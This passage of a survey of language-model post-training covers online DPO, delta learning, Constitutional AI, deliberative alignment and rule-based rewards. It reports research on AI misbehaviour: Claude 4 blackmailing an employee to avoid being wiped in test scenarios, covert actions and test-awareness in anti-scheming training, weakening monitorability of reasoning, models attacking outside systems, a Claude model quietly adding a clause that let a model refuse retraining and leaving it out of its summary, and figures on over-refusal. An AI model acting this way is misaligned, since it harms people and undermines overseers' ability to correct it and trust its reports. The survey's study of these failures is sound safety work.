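| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO improved on the starting model on every benchmark, but every method that used fresh samples did better. On AlpacaEval, offline DPO gained 7 points and online DPO gained 31. Both use the same loss, so the loss was evidently not what held the offline model back. Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly. Their differences on mathematics were within the margin of error, and their order on Arena-Hard depended on the judge. GRPO scored higher with GPT-4o as judge, while online DPO led by 60.1 to 55.0 with an older version of GPT-4.

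The samples did not have to be completely fresh either. On mathematics, answers from a model up to 100 steps old worked as well as answers from the current one. This makes training more efficient, because the developer can generate the answers for all those steps in parallel. On the WildChat prompts, where a full pass took only 32 steps, training was too unstable when the model generating the answers was updated only every 100 steps.

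Training on fresh samples also caused problems. In mathematics, answers could shrink drastically when the researchers left the reference model fixed, so they updated it along with the model being trained. On open-ended requests, answers grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. Training on WildChat alone reduced the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both tasks together avoided this drop and gave scores of 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval.

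Likelihood displacement was not a serious problem on mathematics. The chosen answers' probabilities did not fall much, and adding an SFT term to protect them did not help.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 2024 programming experiments, in which iterative DPO made the model worse. One difference is that Xu, Fu and colleagues sampled only five programs per problem on APPS and used the dataset's own solution when none of them worked. Many of the chosen answers therefore did not come from the model. The Meta study covers only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and no programming tasks.

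### What a separate preference model adds

Iterative DPO often outperforms offline DPO even when its reward model was trained on the same preference pairs. This is puzzling, because the reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than those pairs do. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attribute much of the advantage to having an explicit preference model (a separate reward model).

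Their controlled experiments used Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and conversations from Anthropic. A larger model, rather than people, labelled the pairs and judged the results. The explicit reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and trained on the same pairs. It predicted the labeller's preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, and was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 new answers. This agrees with the earlier comparison by Razin, Lin and colleagues.

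Zhang and colleagues suggest that the implicit reward is too flexible. When they flipped preference labels at random, the implicit reward could memorise the meaningless labels, while the explicit model stayed at chance.

They then designed a method, DP3O, that uses an explicit model but no new answers. DPO treats every label as certain. DP3O replaces that certainty with a target probability

$$t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

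where $\hat p$ is the explicit model's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer is better, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO. If $\hat p$ is 0.7 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the target is 0.85, and the loss is lowest when the margin is 1.73. The margin therefore has a finite target, which ordinary DPO lacks when the labels all agree.

| Method | Average win rate (%) | Gain in true reward | Training time (hours) |
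|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 1.39 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 1.71 | 2.67 |

DP3O closed about half of the gap with iterative DPO in win rate and a third of the gap in reward, so Zhang and colleagues are generous in calling the two methods' performance comparable. They accept that learning from the model's own answers probably accounts for some of the remaining difference.

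An explicit reward model can also make results worse. With 45% of the labels flipped, the average win rate was 37.6% for offline DPO and 39.9% for DP3O. Iterative DPO's fell to 11.3% because it kept training on pairs selected using a bad reward model.

The explanations all assume that a fixed set of pairs provides little information about answers outside it, and that offline DPO generalises poorly to those answers. They differ on how much each remedy contributes. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same scorer for offline and online DPO, so a better scorer cannot explain offline DPO's shortfall in their experiments. Zhang and colleagues found that DP3O improved on DPO without any new answers, which means fresh samples explain at most part of iterative DPO's lead there. Neither study varied both factors in one experiment, and each remedy's contribution may well differ between tasks.

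### Delta learning in Olmo 3

Developers can also keep the data fixed and choose better pairs. According to Lambert, work around Tülu 3 in 2024 suggested that some of the answers should come from the model being tuned. The following year, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 instead relied on "delta learning", the idea that the difference between the two answers matters more than how good either one is or which model wrote it.

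*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, describes how this worked for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering. Its developers ran SFT first, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For DPO, they used 200,000 prompts, with answers from Qwen3 32B as the chosen ones and answers from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones, and no judge compared the two. They had found that further SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers made their model worse, but the same answers became useful when paired with much weaker ones.

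DPO's gradient may explain this. An SFT step moves the model towards everything in an answer, including its faults. A DPO step follows the difference between the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers, so what the two have in common largely cancels out, leaving what the stronger model did differently.

The scores of the 7-billion-parameter model after each stage, in percent, show what DPO contributed.

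| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Safety tests | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

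DPO produced nearly all of the gain in programming and most of the gain on AIME and AlpacaEval. It slightly lowered the MATH and IFEval scores, and reinforcement learning then raised them above their starting level.

The stronger model's answers also differ in ways that have nothing to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, analysed this problem for stylistic features such as bullet points. If the stronger model uses a feature in a fraction $p_c$ of its answers and the weaker one in a fraction $p_r$, someone who looks only at that feature can pick out the chosen answer with accuracy

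$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

If the fractions are 80% and 30%, the accuracy is 75%. Collecting more data does not help, because the same two models write every pair.

To test this, they took a preference dataset built from many models' answers and a judge's rankings, and replaced the answers with ones from a single pair of models. They tried several pairs, including the two Qwen models used for Olmo 3, though with reasoning switched off. The original dataset raised OLMo 2 1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. The single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.1 points on average.

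Across the trained models, the implicit reward was about 27% more accurate at picking the chosen answer when the data came from a single pair of generators. The models had apparently learned to recognise which generator wrote an answer. For one pair, a simple classifier could perfectly separate chosen from rejected answers to mathematics problems by formatting alone. Drawing the answers from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average for three of the four models tested, but the results stayed well below those from the judged data.

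Curci and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on answers without long reasoning, so their results do not contradict the gains in Olmo 3 Think. Olmo 3's developers used one pair of models there because few open models published their reasoning. For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, they combined delta pairs with judged ones and found that the two complemented each other. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the mixture as 125,000 delta pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model and 10,000 multi-turn pairs.

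The same study found that Olmo 3 7B agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after the DPO stage as before it, and that reinforcement learning did not undo the change. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training on the delta pairs alone. A difference in capability between two models can evidently come with differences in behaviour.

### Nemotron 3 and LFM2

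Lambert describes two more recipes from late 2025 that combine DPO with other methods. For Nemotron 3, NVIDIA used "mixed preference optimisation", a single offline stage that adds DPO's loss to a loss for classifying individual answers as good or bad. A generative reward model, which writes out its assessment, scored the data.

Liquid AI tuned LFM2 with length-normalised DPO on semi-online data, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Length normalisation usually means dividing each answer's log-ratio, written $\ell_\theta(y)$ as in IPO's loss, by its number of tokens:

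$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\frac{\ell_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \beta\,\frac{\ell_\theta(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)$$

If training makes every token 5% more likely, the normalised log-ratio is 0.049 regardless of the answer's length. SimPO also averages over tokens, but unlike this loss, it doesn't use a reference model.

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, compared normalised DPO with ordinary DPO on Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model. With the best settings for each, the two had almost the same quality, but the normalised version's answers were 16% shorter and its KL divergence from the SFT model was 26% lower. It was also less sensitive to the choice of settings, which matters to developers who cannot run a long search. However, it does not remove other shortcuts. Curci and colleagues used the same loss and still found that models exploited style.

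### A solid model but not the best

Lambert thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one. He writes that in controlled comparisons, DPO and its variants come out "a hair behind" reinforcement learning. He thinks DPO suits recipes like Olmo's, which draw training data from many teacher models, and may add less in cleaner recipes. DPO's main attraction is that developers can test changes to their data quickly.

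The evidence supports this view for DPO on fixed data, and Lanchantin and colleagues measured a substantial gap on open-ended requests. It does not support it for DPO's loss function, which matched GRPO when the pairs were recent. Olmo 3 provides evidence on both sides. Reinforcement learning added 12 points on IFEval after DPO had added none, but it added almost nothing in programming, where DPO had already added 7 points. Since reinforcement learning started from the DPO model, those scores do not show how much it would have improved the model without DPO.

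Lambert expects the margin to last, because developers now build reinforcement learning systems to train reasoning models and can use the same systems for preferences. Online DPO needs much of the same infrastructure, including a fast way to generate answers and a scorer for them, so it lacks most of the simplicity that made DPO attractive.

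## Training on written principles

In the methods described so far, the model learns from examples, comparisons or scores, and never sees any written guidelines that people may have followed in producing them. Developers can instead give the guidelines to a language model and have it produce the training data. People then label much less data, and the result depends on what the guidelines say and how well the model applies them.

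### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic set out the best-known early version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They started from a helpful-only model, which they had tuned with RLHF to be useful but not to refuse harmful requests. Their "constitution" was a list of short principles in plain English, many of them different ways of asking for the less harmful answer.

The first half of the method produces example answers. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the helpful-only model names an app that will do it. A program then picks a principle at random and prompts the model to point out anything harmful in its answer. The model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, the model advises against the idea and warns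 of legal trouble. The researchers repeated the critique and revision four times for each request, drawing a new principle each time.

They then fine-tuned a base model on the requests and the revised answers, using the ordinary SFT loss. They left out the critiques and the original answers, and added the helpful-only model's answers to harmless prompts to keep the new model useful.

The second half is RLHF with a different labeller. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful request. A feedback model reads the request, one principle and both answers, labelled A and B, and has to say which answer fits the principle better. The researchers used its probabilities for the two letters as the label. If it gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.2, rescaling them to add up to 1 gives $p = 0.75$ for A. A preference model (their name for a reward model) then learns from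 these labels by minimising

$$-\,p\,\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_A)-r_\phi(x,y_B)\big)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_B)-r_\phi(x,y_A)\big)$$

When $p$ is 1, this is the reward model's loss from RLHF. When $p$ is 0.75, the loss is lowest when A's score is $\log 3$, or about 1.1 points, higher than B's. The researchers also let the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. That made its labels overconfident, with $p$ close to 0 or 1, so they limited $p$ to between 0.4 and 0.6.

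Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF, with the same objective. Only the source of some of the feedback has changed.

| Ingredient | RLHF for a helpful and harmless model | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of which answer is more helpful | People | People |
| Comparisons of which answer is less harmful | People | An AI model applying the principles |
| Example answers to harmful requests | People, or a model with human feedback | The model's own revisions |
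| Harmful requests to train on | People | People, plus more that a model wrote |
| The standard | Guidelines for labellers | Written principles |

Human labels also shaped the helpful-only model that wrote the first answers, so the method still relied on human judgements of usefulness, though no longer of harm.

Crowd workers judged the final model less harmful than one that Anthropic had trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was also less evasive, and usually explained why it objected to a request. But too much training against the preference model over-optimised for the AI labeller's preferences and made the final model harsh or formulaic. It began adding stock reassurance to many replies, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

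Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google later compared the two sources of labels directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained one model on human comparisons of summaries and another on comparisons by an AI model. Human judges preferred the summaries of the model trained on human labels to those of the SFT model 73% of the time. For the model trained on AI labels, the figure was 71%, which was not a significant difference. In a dialogue task, the judges rated 88% of answers as harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after human labels and 64% after SFT alone.

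AI labels are also far cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Buying more labels averages out noise but doesn't remove a bias they all share.

### Deliberative alignment

A model tuned with Constitutional AI need not be trained on the constitution's text, since the principles appear only in the prompts used to make its training data. The model has to infer the principles from that data. In *Deliberative Alignment* (December 2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models on the text of a safety policy and taught them to reason from it before answering. They developed the method for the o-series, OpenAI's first models to write out long reasoning before replying.

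The researchers began with a reasoning model that had no safety training. They gave it requests along with the policy, including the detailed rules for each kind of request, and asked it to work out what the policy required. A judge model that also had the policy scored the results, and the researchers kept the good ones. They then deleted the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers, so that it had to learn to recall and apply the rules without seeing them in the prompt.

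In the second stage, the model answered further requests, the judge scored the answers against the policy, and reinforcement learning trained the model to score higher. The judge did not see the model's reasoning at this stage because the researchers worried that rewarding the reasoning directly would teach the model to write thoughts that look good while hiding what it was doing. People wrote the policy but did not write any of the example answers or label any of the model's outputs.

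In one of the paper's examples, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution cipher to ask for ways to take payments for an adult website that the police can't trace. The o1 model decodes the message, recalls that the policy forbids helping with wrongdoing, and declines in one sentence.

o1 resisted attempts to trick it into breaking the rules much better than GPT-4o did, and it also refused fewer harmless requests. Methods that reduce one of these errors often increase the other. Training with both stages worked better than training with either alone, and it made the model follow the policy more reliably than giving it the policy text when a user asked a question. Models trained only on ordinary English requests also handled encoded requests and requests in other languages.

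Those tests mostly concerned requests for forbidden content. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tried the method on a harder problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They taught o3 and o4-mini a short policy against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information, then tested the models in 26 settings that differed from the training cases. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

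The models' reasoning also included more references to possibly being in a test. The researchers manipulated this awareness and found that believing they were being tested lowered the models' rate of covert actions, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. Some serious failures also remained.

The researchers could check for this because the models wrote down their reasoning, but that check may be getting weaker. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who works on the team at Anthropic that studies what happens inside models, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has reported a similar loss of monitorability between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A model may cite the right policy in its reasoning and still act on something it does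 not write down.

### Teaching reasons instead of actions

The written principles have grown since 2022. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* is now a long description of the character and values the company wants the model to have. It is addressed mainly to the model, and Anthropic uses it directly in training. OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec. Training examples cannot cover every situation such a document is meant to govern, so a developer needs to know which kinds of training data change the model's behaviour in situations the examples do not cover.

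*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this question using a fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In one invented scenario, an AI agent reads a company's email and finds that an employee is having an affair and is about to have the agent wiped. Claude 4 sometimes tried to save itself by threatening to reveal the affair. Other scenarios gave the model an incentive to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

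The researchers attribute the misbehaviour to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, almost all of which consisted of chat conversations without the tools that an agent uses. They think that outside that setting, the model fell back on what it had absorbed in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the scenarios when the AI had a name other than Claude. The researchers also considered whether some part of training had rewarded the misbehaviour by mistake, but rejected this because it declined during reinforcement learning.

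The researchers first tried training on cases like those in the tests. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misbehaviour on the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

Next, the researchers had Claude write new answers under a system prompt that told it to think about the role of AI agents, avoid deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed this instruction before training. The model had already resisted temptation in the earlier transcripts, but now it explained its ethical reasons at greater length, and training on these answers cut the rate to about 3%.

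In the most efficient dataset, which contained no such scenarios, a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. In one example, a security engineer at an electricity grid wants to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval because attacks now move faster than staff can. Claude declines to pick a threshold. It asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, suggests automating only small, reversible measures, and says that operations staff and senior leaders should make the decision.

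To build this dataset, Claude drafted a situation based on one section of the constitution, improved the wording of the user's message, and wrote an answer. A new instance of Claude then read the exchange alongside that section and rewrote the answer to fit the section better.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
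| Cases like the test, model resists | 30 | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, answers with fuller ethical reasoning | 30 | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 | 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | – | 19% |
| Advice to users | 3 | 1% or less |

The advice data matched the largest set of test-like cases with about 1/28 as much text. Most of the effect came from the final rewrite, since leaving it out raised the rate to 19%. Leaving out the step that improved the users' messages raised the rate only to 2%, a change within the margin of error.

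### Why the test improved and the audits did not

Anthropic also runs a broader automated audit for misaligned behaviour. Training on cases like the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall result in an older version of the audit.

The researchers attribute the blackmail to a more general failure. Training on thousands of scenarios structured like the test can teach a model to recognise that structure and decline, but is unlikely to change its behaviour in situations that look different. Advice about copyright disputes or power grids doesn't share that structure, so if training on it improves the test result, the model is more likely to have learned something general.

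Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases resembling the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. It still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training, in situations far from those cases. A developer who trains on a test also can no longer use it as a warning, because the score improves whether or not the underlying fault is gone.

This comparison does not fully separate the effect of the situations from the effect of the answers. The advice dataset covered different situations from the test-like cases, but Claude had also rewritten every answer in it to follow the constitution. Advice without that rewrite hardly helped, so differing from the test was not enough by itself. The researchers did not report rewriting the answers to the test-like cases in the same way.

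"Reasons" here means the explanation in the answer itself. Kutasov and colleagues switched off the model's separate reasoning when they made these datasets, whereas deliberative alignment trains models on such reasoning.

### Documents about the constitution and stories about AIs

The same project also tested training on text with no user or assistant in it. Claude wrote blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents consistent with a world in which Anthropic had published its constitution. For variety, it listed about a hundred document types, divided them into several thousand subtypes, then wrote and edited documents for each. Some were neutral about the constitution or critical of it. The researchers trained a base model on the documents, using the pretraining objective, and then fine-tuned it on ordinary chats. Developers can also add documents like these to pretraining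 itself.

In this experiment, the comparison model trained without the documents used blackmail 65% of the time. This figure is not comparable with the 22% above because the model's training differed from that of the finished Claude Sonnet 4. Training on a large set of constitution documents and stories cut the rate to 19%, and it was still falling as the researchers added text. None of the stories was written to target blackmail or the other test scenarios.

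Documents also taught the constitution's contents better than chats did. The researchers turned each document into a question and answer and trained separate models on the two versions. The models trained on documents recalled more facts and invented fewer. One possible reason is that a base model already learns facts from documents, while training it on chats that confidently state unfamiliar facts may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

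A model could learn to recite the constitution without following it. Models that did better on open-ended questions about their values also blackmailed less often, so the training had changed more than their recall. Yet the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Evidently, some of what they had learned was about a character called Claude, with whom they did not fully identify.

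Stories can include a character's thoughts as well as its actions. Training on about 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that followed the constitution significantly reduced misbehaviour. The researchers also had a language model write about 12,000 stories showing what they call good "mental health", with characters who set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers do not know whether the psychological theme mattered, and any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

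These gains could have disappeared in later training, so the researchers ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller model. The versions trained on the constitution documents kept their lead over the one that was not. In a separate experiment, they added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat-based safety training, although no task needed a tool. Scores on the agent tests then improved somewhat faster. This supports their view that the original problem was a gap in coverage.

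### How well the training generalises

In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey gave a less encouraging assessment, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Events in 2026 support this. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never resorted to blackmail in the tests. Yet later Claude models attacked real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to weak operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. That willingness resembles the fault that the advice data was meant to correct.

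*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* offers evidence on the other side. It covered ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The automated researchers' best fixes also worked on a benchmark they had not optimised for, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten faults already had public benchmarks, and a developer cannot optimise against a fault that nobody has described yet.

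Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating. This limit matters more as developers devote more of their training to reinforcement learning on long tasks, because a few million tokens of good advice may have to counteract a large amount of practice at completing tasks. The experiments so far show that some datasets generalize much further than others, but they used older models and mostly Anthropic's own tests.

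### Errors by the model that applies the text

If an AI model writes or grades the training data, its mistakes can end up in the model being trained. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI models of four sizes as graders, using simple yes-or-no questions such as whether an answer contained an apology. The smallest model was right 44% of the time on average and the largest 94%. At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues tried choosing transcripts by the scores of their RLHF preference model, but this worked worse than the filter that had reached 15%. They suspect that the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging how to behave in those situations.

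When a model writes the training documents, its own values can also end up in them. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to write documents that would make a model more willing to accept correction and retraining by humans, even in extreme cases. Claude added a clause that let a model refuse to carry out changes it found abhorrent, but left the clause out of its summary of the instructions, so a person who read only the summary would have missed it. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many documents it was trained on, although the technique worked for other beliefs. Lundqvist suspects that the idea for the clause came from Claude's own constitution. This is a single case, which Lundqvist calls highly anecdotal.

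Still, a model can write training data that is better than its own default behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice data that cut its own misbehaviour from 22% to about 1%. Given the relevant part of the constitution and time to revise, it wrote better answers than it gave by default, and training made those answers its default. The helpful-only model in Constitutional AI also improved on its first answer when it corrected its advice about the wifi. The researchers used Sonnet 4 to write the advice data because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the fault they were trying to fix.

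Human labellers make systematic errors as well. In one of OpenAI's experiments, Mu and colleagues found that some labellers favoured replies about self-harm that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which was no use to people elsewhere. A developer can correct an AI grader's instructions and rerun the grader overnight, while correcting a human dataset often means paying for new labels. Someone must first notice the error, so people still need to read samples of the data.

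### Broad principles and the choice of text

Mu and colleagues criticise Constitutional AI for relying on instructions as general as "choose the response that is less harmful", which leave the AI model to decide what counts as harmful. They argue that a deployed product needs detailed policies on which requests to refuse and in what style, and that models judge one specific point more accurately than a whole policy at once. Their method scores responses against narrow rules during training.

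Anthropic's reply, in *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), is that no document can anticipate every value that may come up in millions of daily conversations, so the company tries to develop judgement that the model can apply in context. The results on advice data give this approach some support, because training on explained judgements carried over to cases that no rule had named. But judgement is harder to check than compliance with a rule. Anyone can test whether a refusal breaks a policy against insulting the user, for example, but it is much harder to tell whether a model has weighed candour against kindness correctly in two languages. Anthropic's study of 300,000 conversations found that the values Claude expresses vary with both the model and the language.

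The two approaches suit different kinds of requests. A fixed rule works for a request for a nerve gas recipe but not for the engineer's question about the power grid. Deliberative alignment used detailed policies for forbidden content, while the advice data covered situations where people could reasonably disagree.

Someone also has to choose the principles. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already agreed on a policy, and treat its design as outside the scope of their work. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that RLHF has the same problem, but less visibly. Labellers make the judgements, but their managers and clients often decide which values the labels should reflect, and most users have little say in either.

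A published text at least lets outsiders compare what the developer intended with what the model does. Anthropic has released its constitution for anyone to use, and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. The company acknowledges that Claude may fall short of the document and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Publishing the text does not reveal the training data made from it, where a clause like the one Lundqvist found could go unnoticed.

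Developers can also ask the public for principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. A model trained on the public version performed about as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias. The organisers still chose whom to ask, which statements to merge and how to turn them into instructions for the model.

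## Rewards computed from rules

Developers can also base the reward directly on written rules, without first turning them into example answers or preference pairs. The term "rule-based reward" covers two methods. In one, an AI grader judges whether an answer follows written rules, such as a rule against insulting the user. In the other, a program checks something exact, such as whether a final answer equals 42 or whether code passes its tests. The program applies the same check every time but measures nothing else. Developers can use a grader to assess conduct that no program can test, although graders make mistakes.

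### Scoring a refusal

In 2024, Mu and colleagues combined an AI grader with RLHF to control when and how OpenAI's models refused requests. Their method, Rule Based Rewards, starts from a policy for which requests the model should answer, refuse briefly, or decline with sympathy, as it should when asked for methods of self-harm. The researchers broke this policy down into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "the answer contains a short apology" or "the answer criticises the user's request or values".

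Suppose a user asks for a malware program and the model writes three answers. One briefly apologises and declines, one calls the request disgraceful and declines, and one supplies the code. A grader model reads each answer with a prompt explaining one proposition, and replies yes or no to whether the proposition is true of that answer. As in Constitutional AI, the method rescales the probabilities of the "yes" and "no" tokens to add up to 1, then uses the rescaled "yes" value as the probability that the proposition is true. The researchers used a helpful-only model as the grader because it labelled forbidden content more precisely.

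The next table shows how the scores might work out. The numbers are invented, and the real method used more propositions.

| | Weight | Brief refusal | Scolding refusal | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Refuses | 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Criticises the user | −1 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Complies | −3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Weighted sum | | 1.91 | 0.48 | −2.94 |
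| Helpful-only reward model | | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| Total reward | | 2.11 | 0.58 | −1.44 |

The total reward is

$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, f_i(x,y)$$

where $r_\phi$ is the score from a reward model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness, $f_i(x,y)$ is the grader's probability for proposition $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. The reward model in the example puts the malware first, because nobody taught it about harm. Adding the rules puts the brief refusal first and the malware last.

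The researchers did not choose the weights by hand. They fitted them to sets of answers whose correct order the policy already determined, using a hinge loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_a,\,y_b)\in D}\max\big(0,\;1+R(x,y_b)-R(x,y_a)\big)$$

Here $y_a$ is the answer that the policy ranks higher. The loss for a pair is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. In the table, the brief refusal leads the scolding one by 1.53, so this pair has no effect on the weights. If the weight for criticising the user were −0.2, the lead would be 0.79 and the loss would be 0.21. Fitting would then make that weight more negative. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 weights for each type of request.

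The method needed few human labels. The researchers labeled 518 answers by hand and used them to test and improve the grader's prompts. They also had about 6,700 prompts that automated tools had collected and sorted, and a model wrote four answers to each. When a prompt called for a refusal, the four were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. Because the researchers had asked for each type of answer, they knew how the four ranked without having anyone compare them. The ideal answers also served as SFT data.

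Here the grader's scores enter the reward directly, whereas Constitutional AI trains a preference model on an AI model's labels. Mu and colleagues argue that instructions can get lost when a reward model has to infer them from labelled answers. For example, the first version of their comparison model, trained on human safety labels, refused every harmless request in their evaluation. The labellers had included too few bad refusals of harmless requests, so the reward model learned to score refusals almost as highly as useful answers, even though safety data was only 1% of its training data. The researchers added refusals to the data as examples of bad answers and trained the model again.

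### Rules against human safety labels

The main experiment compared three large models. The first used only helpfulness data, the second added the corrected human safety labels, and the third used the rules in place of those labels. Researchers on the team then judged the models' answers without knowing which model had produced each one. They thought 283 of the prompts should be answered and 70 refused.

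| Training | Safe answers (%) | Safe requests not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6 | 98.1 |
| With human safety data | 100 | 84.7 |
| With rules | 97.3 | 97.0 |

Training on human data eliminated every unsafe answer in this test, but the model then refused about one safe request in seven. Training with the rules eliminated over half of the helpful-only model's unsafe answers and raised over-refusal by about one percentage point. Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into an F1 score (their harmonic mean), which is 97.1 for the rules, 95.8 for helpful-only training and 91.7 for human data. The rules' lead over helpful-only training is small, given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8 points.

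The rules made a much larger difference on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat. The share of safe answers was 69.3% with helpful-only training, 96.0% with the rules, and 99.8% with human data. A developer who mainly wanted to avoid forbidden content would therefore have chosen the human data, which resulted in about 2 unsafe answers per 1,000, compared with 40 for the rules.

The WildChat figures and some of the other metrics come from the same grader and propositions that the researchers used in training. A model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes could look safer on these tests than it is. However, two other classifiers ranked the models in the same order. One rated 99.0% of answers safe after training on human data and 95.9% after training with the rules, and the other rated 98.8% and 95.2% safe.

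The grader has to be good, because in experiments with a smaller policy model, weaker graders led the model to refuse more harmless requests, while safety stayed about the same. Training on a larger share of prompts that call for refusal made the model safer but also more likely to over-refuse.

The method supplements RLHF rather than replacing it. The reward model trained on human comparisons still scores answers for usefulness, and removing its score for the safety prompts slightly increased over-refusals. The rules can also correct an overly cautious reward model. Adding them to the reward model trained on human safety data reduced over-refusals by 16%. Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay, whose important qualities are hard to state as propositions.

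### Rubric rewards

In 2025 and 2026, developers extended grader-based rewards to such tasks by giving the grader a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that often applies to only one prompt. A common form of the reward is

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

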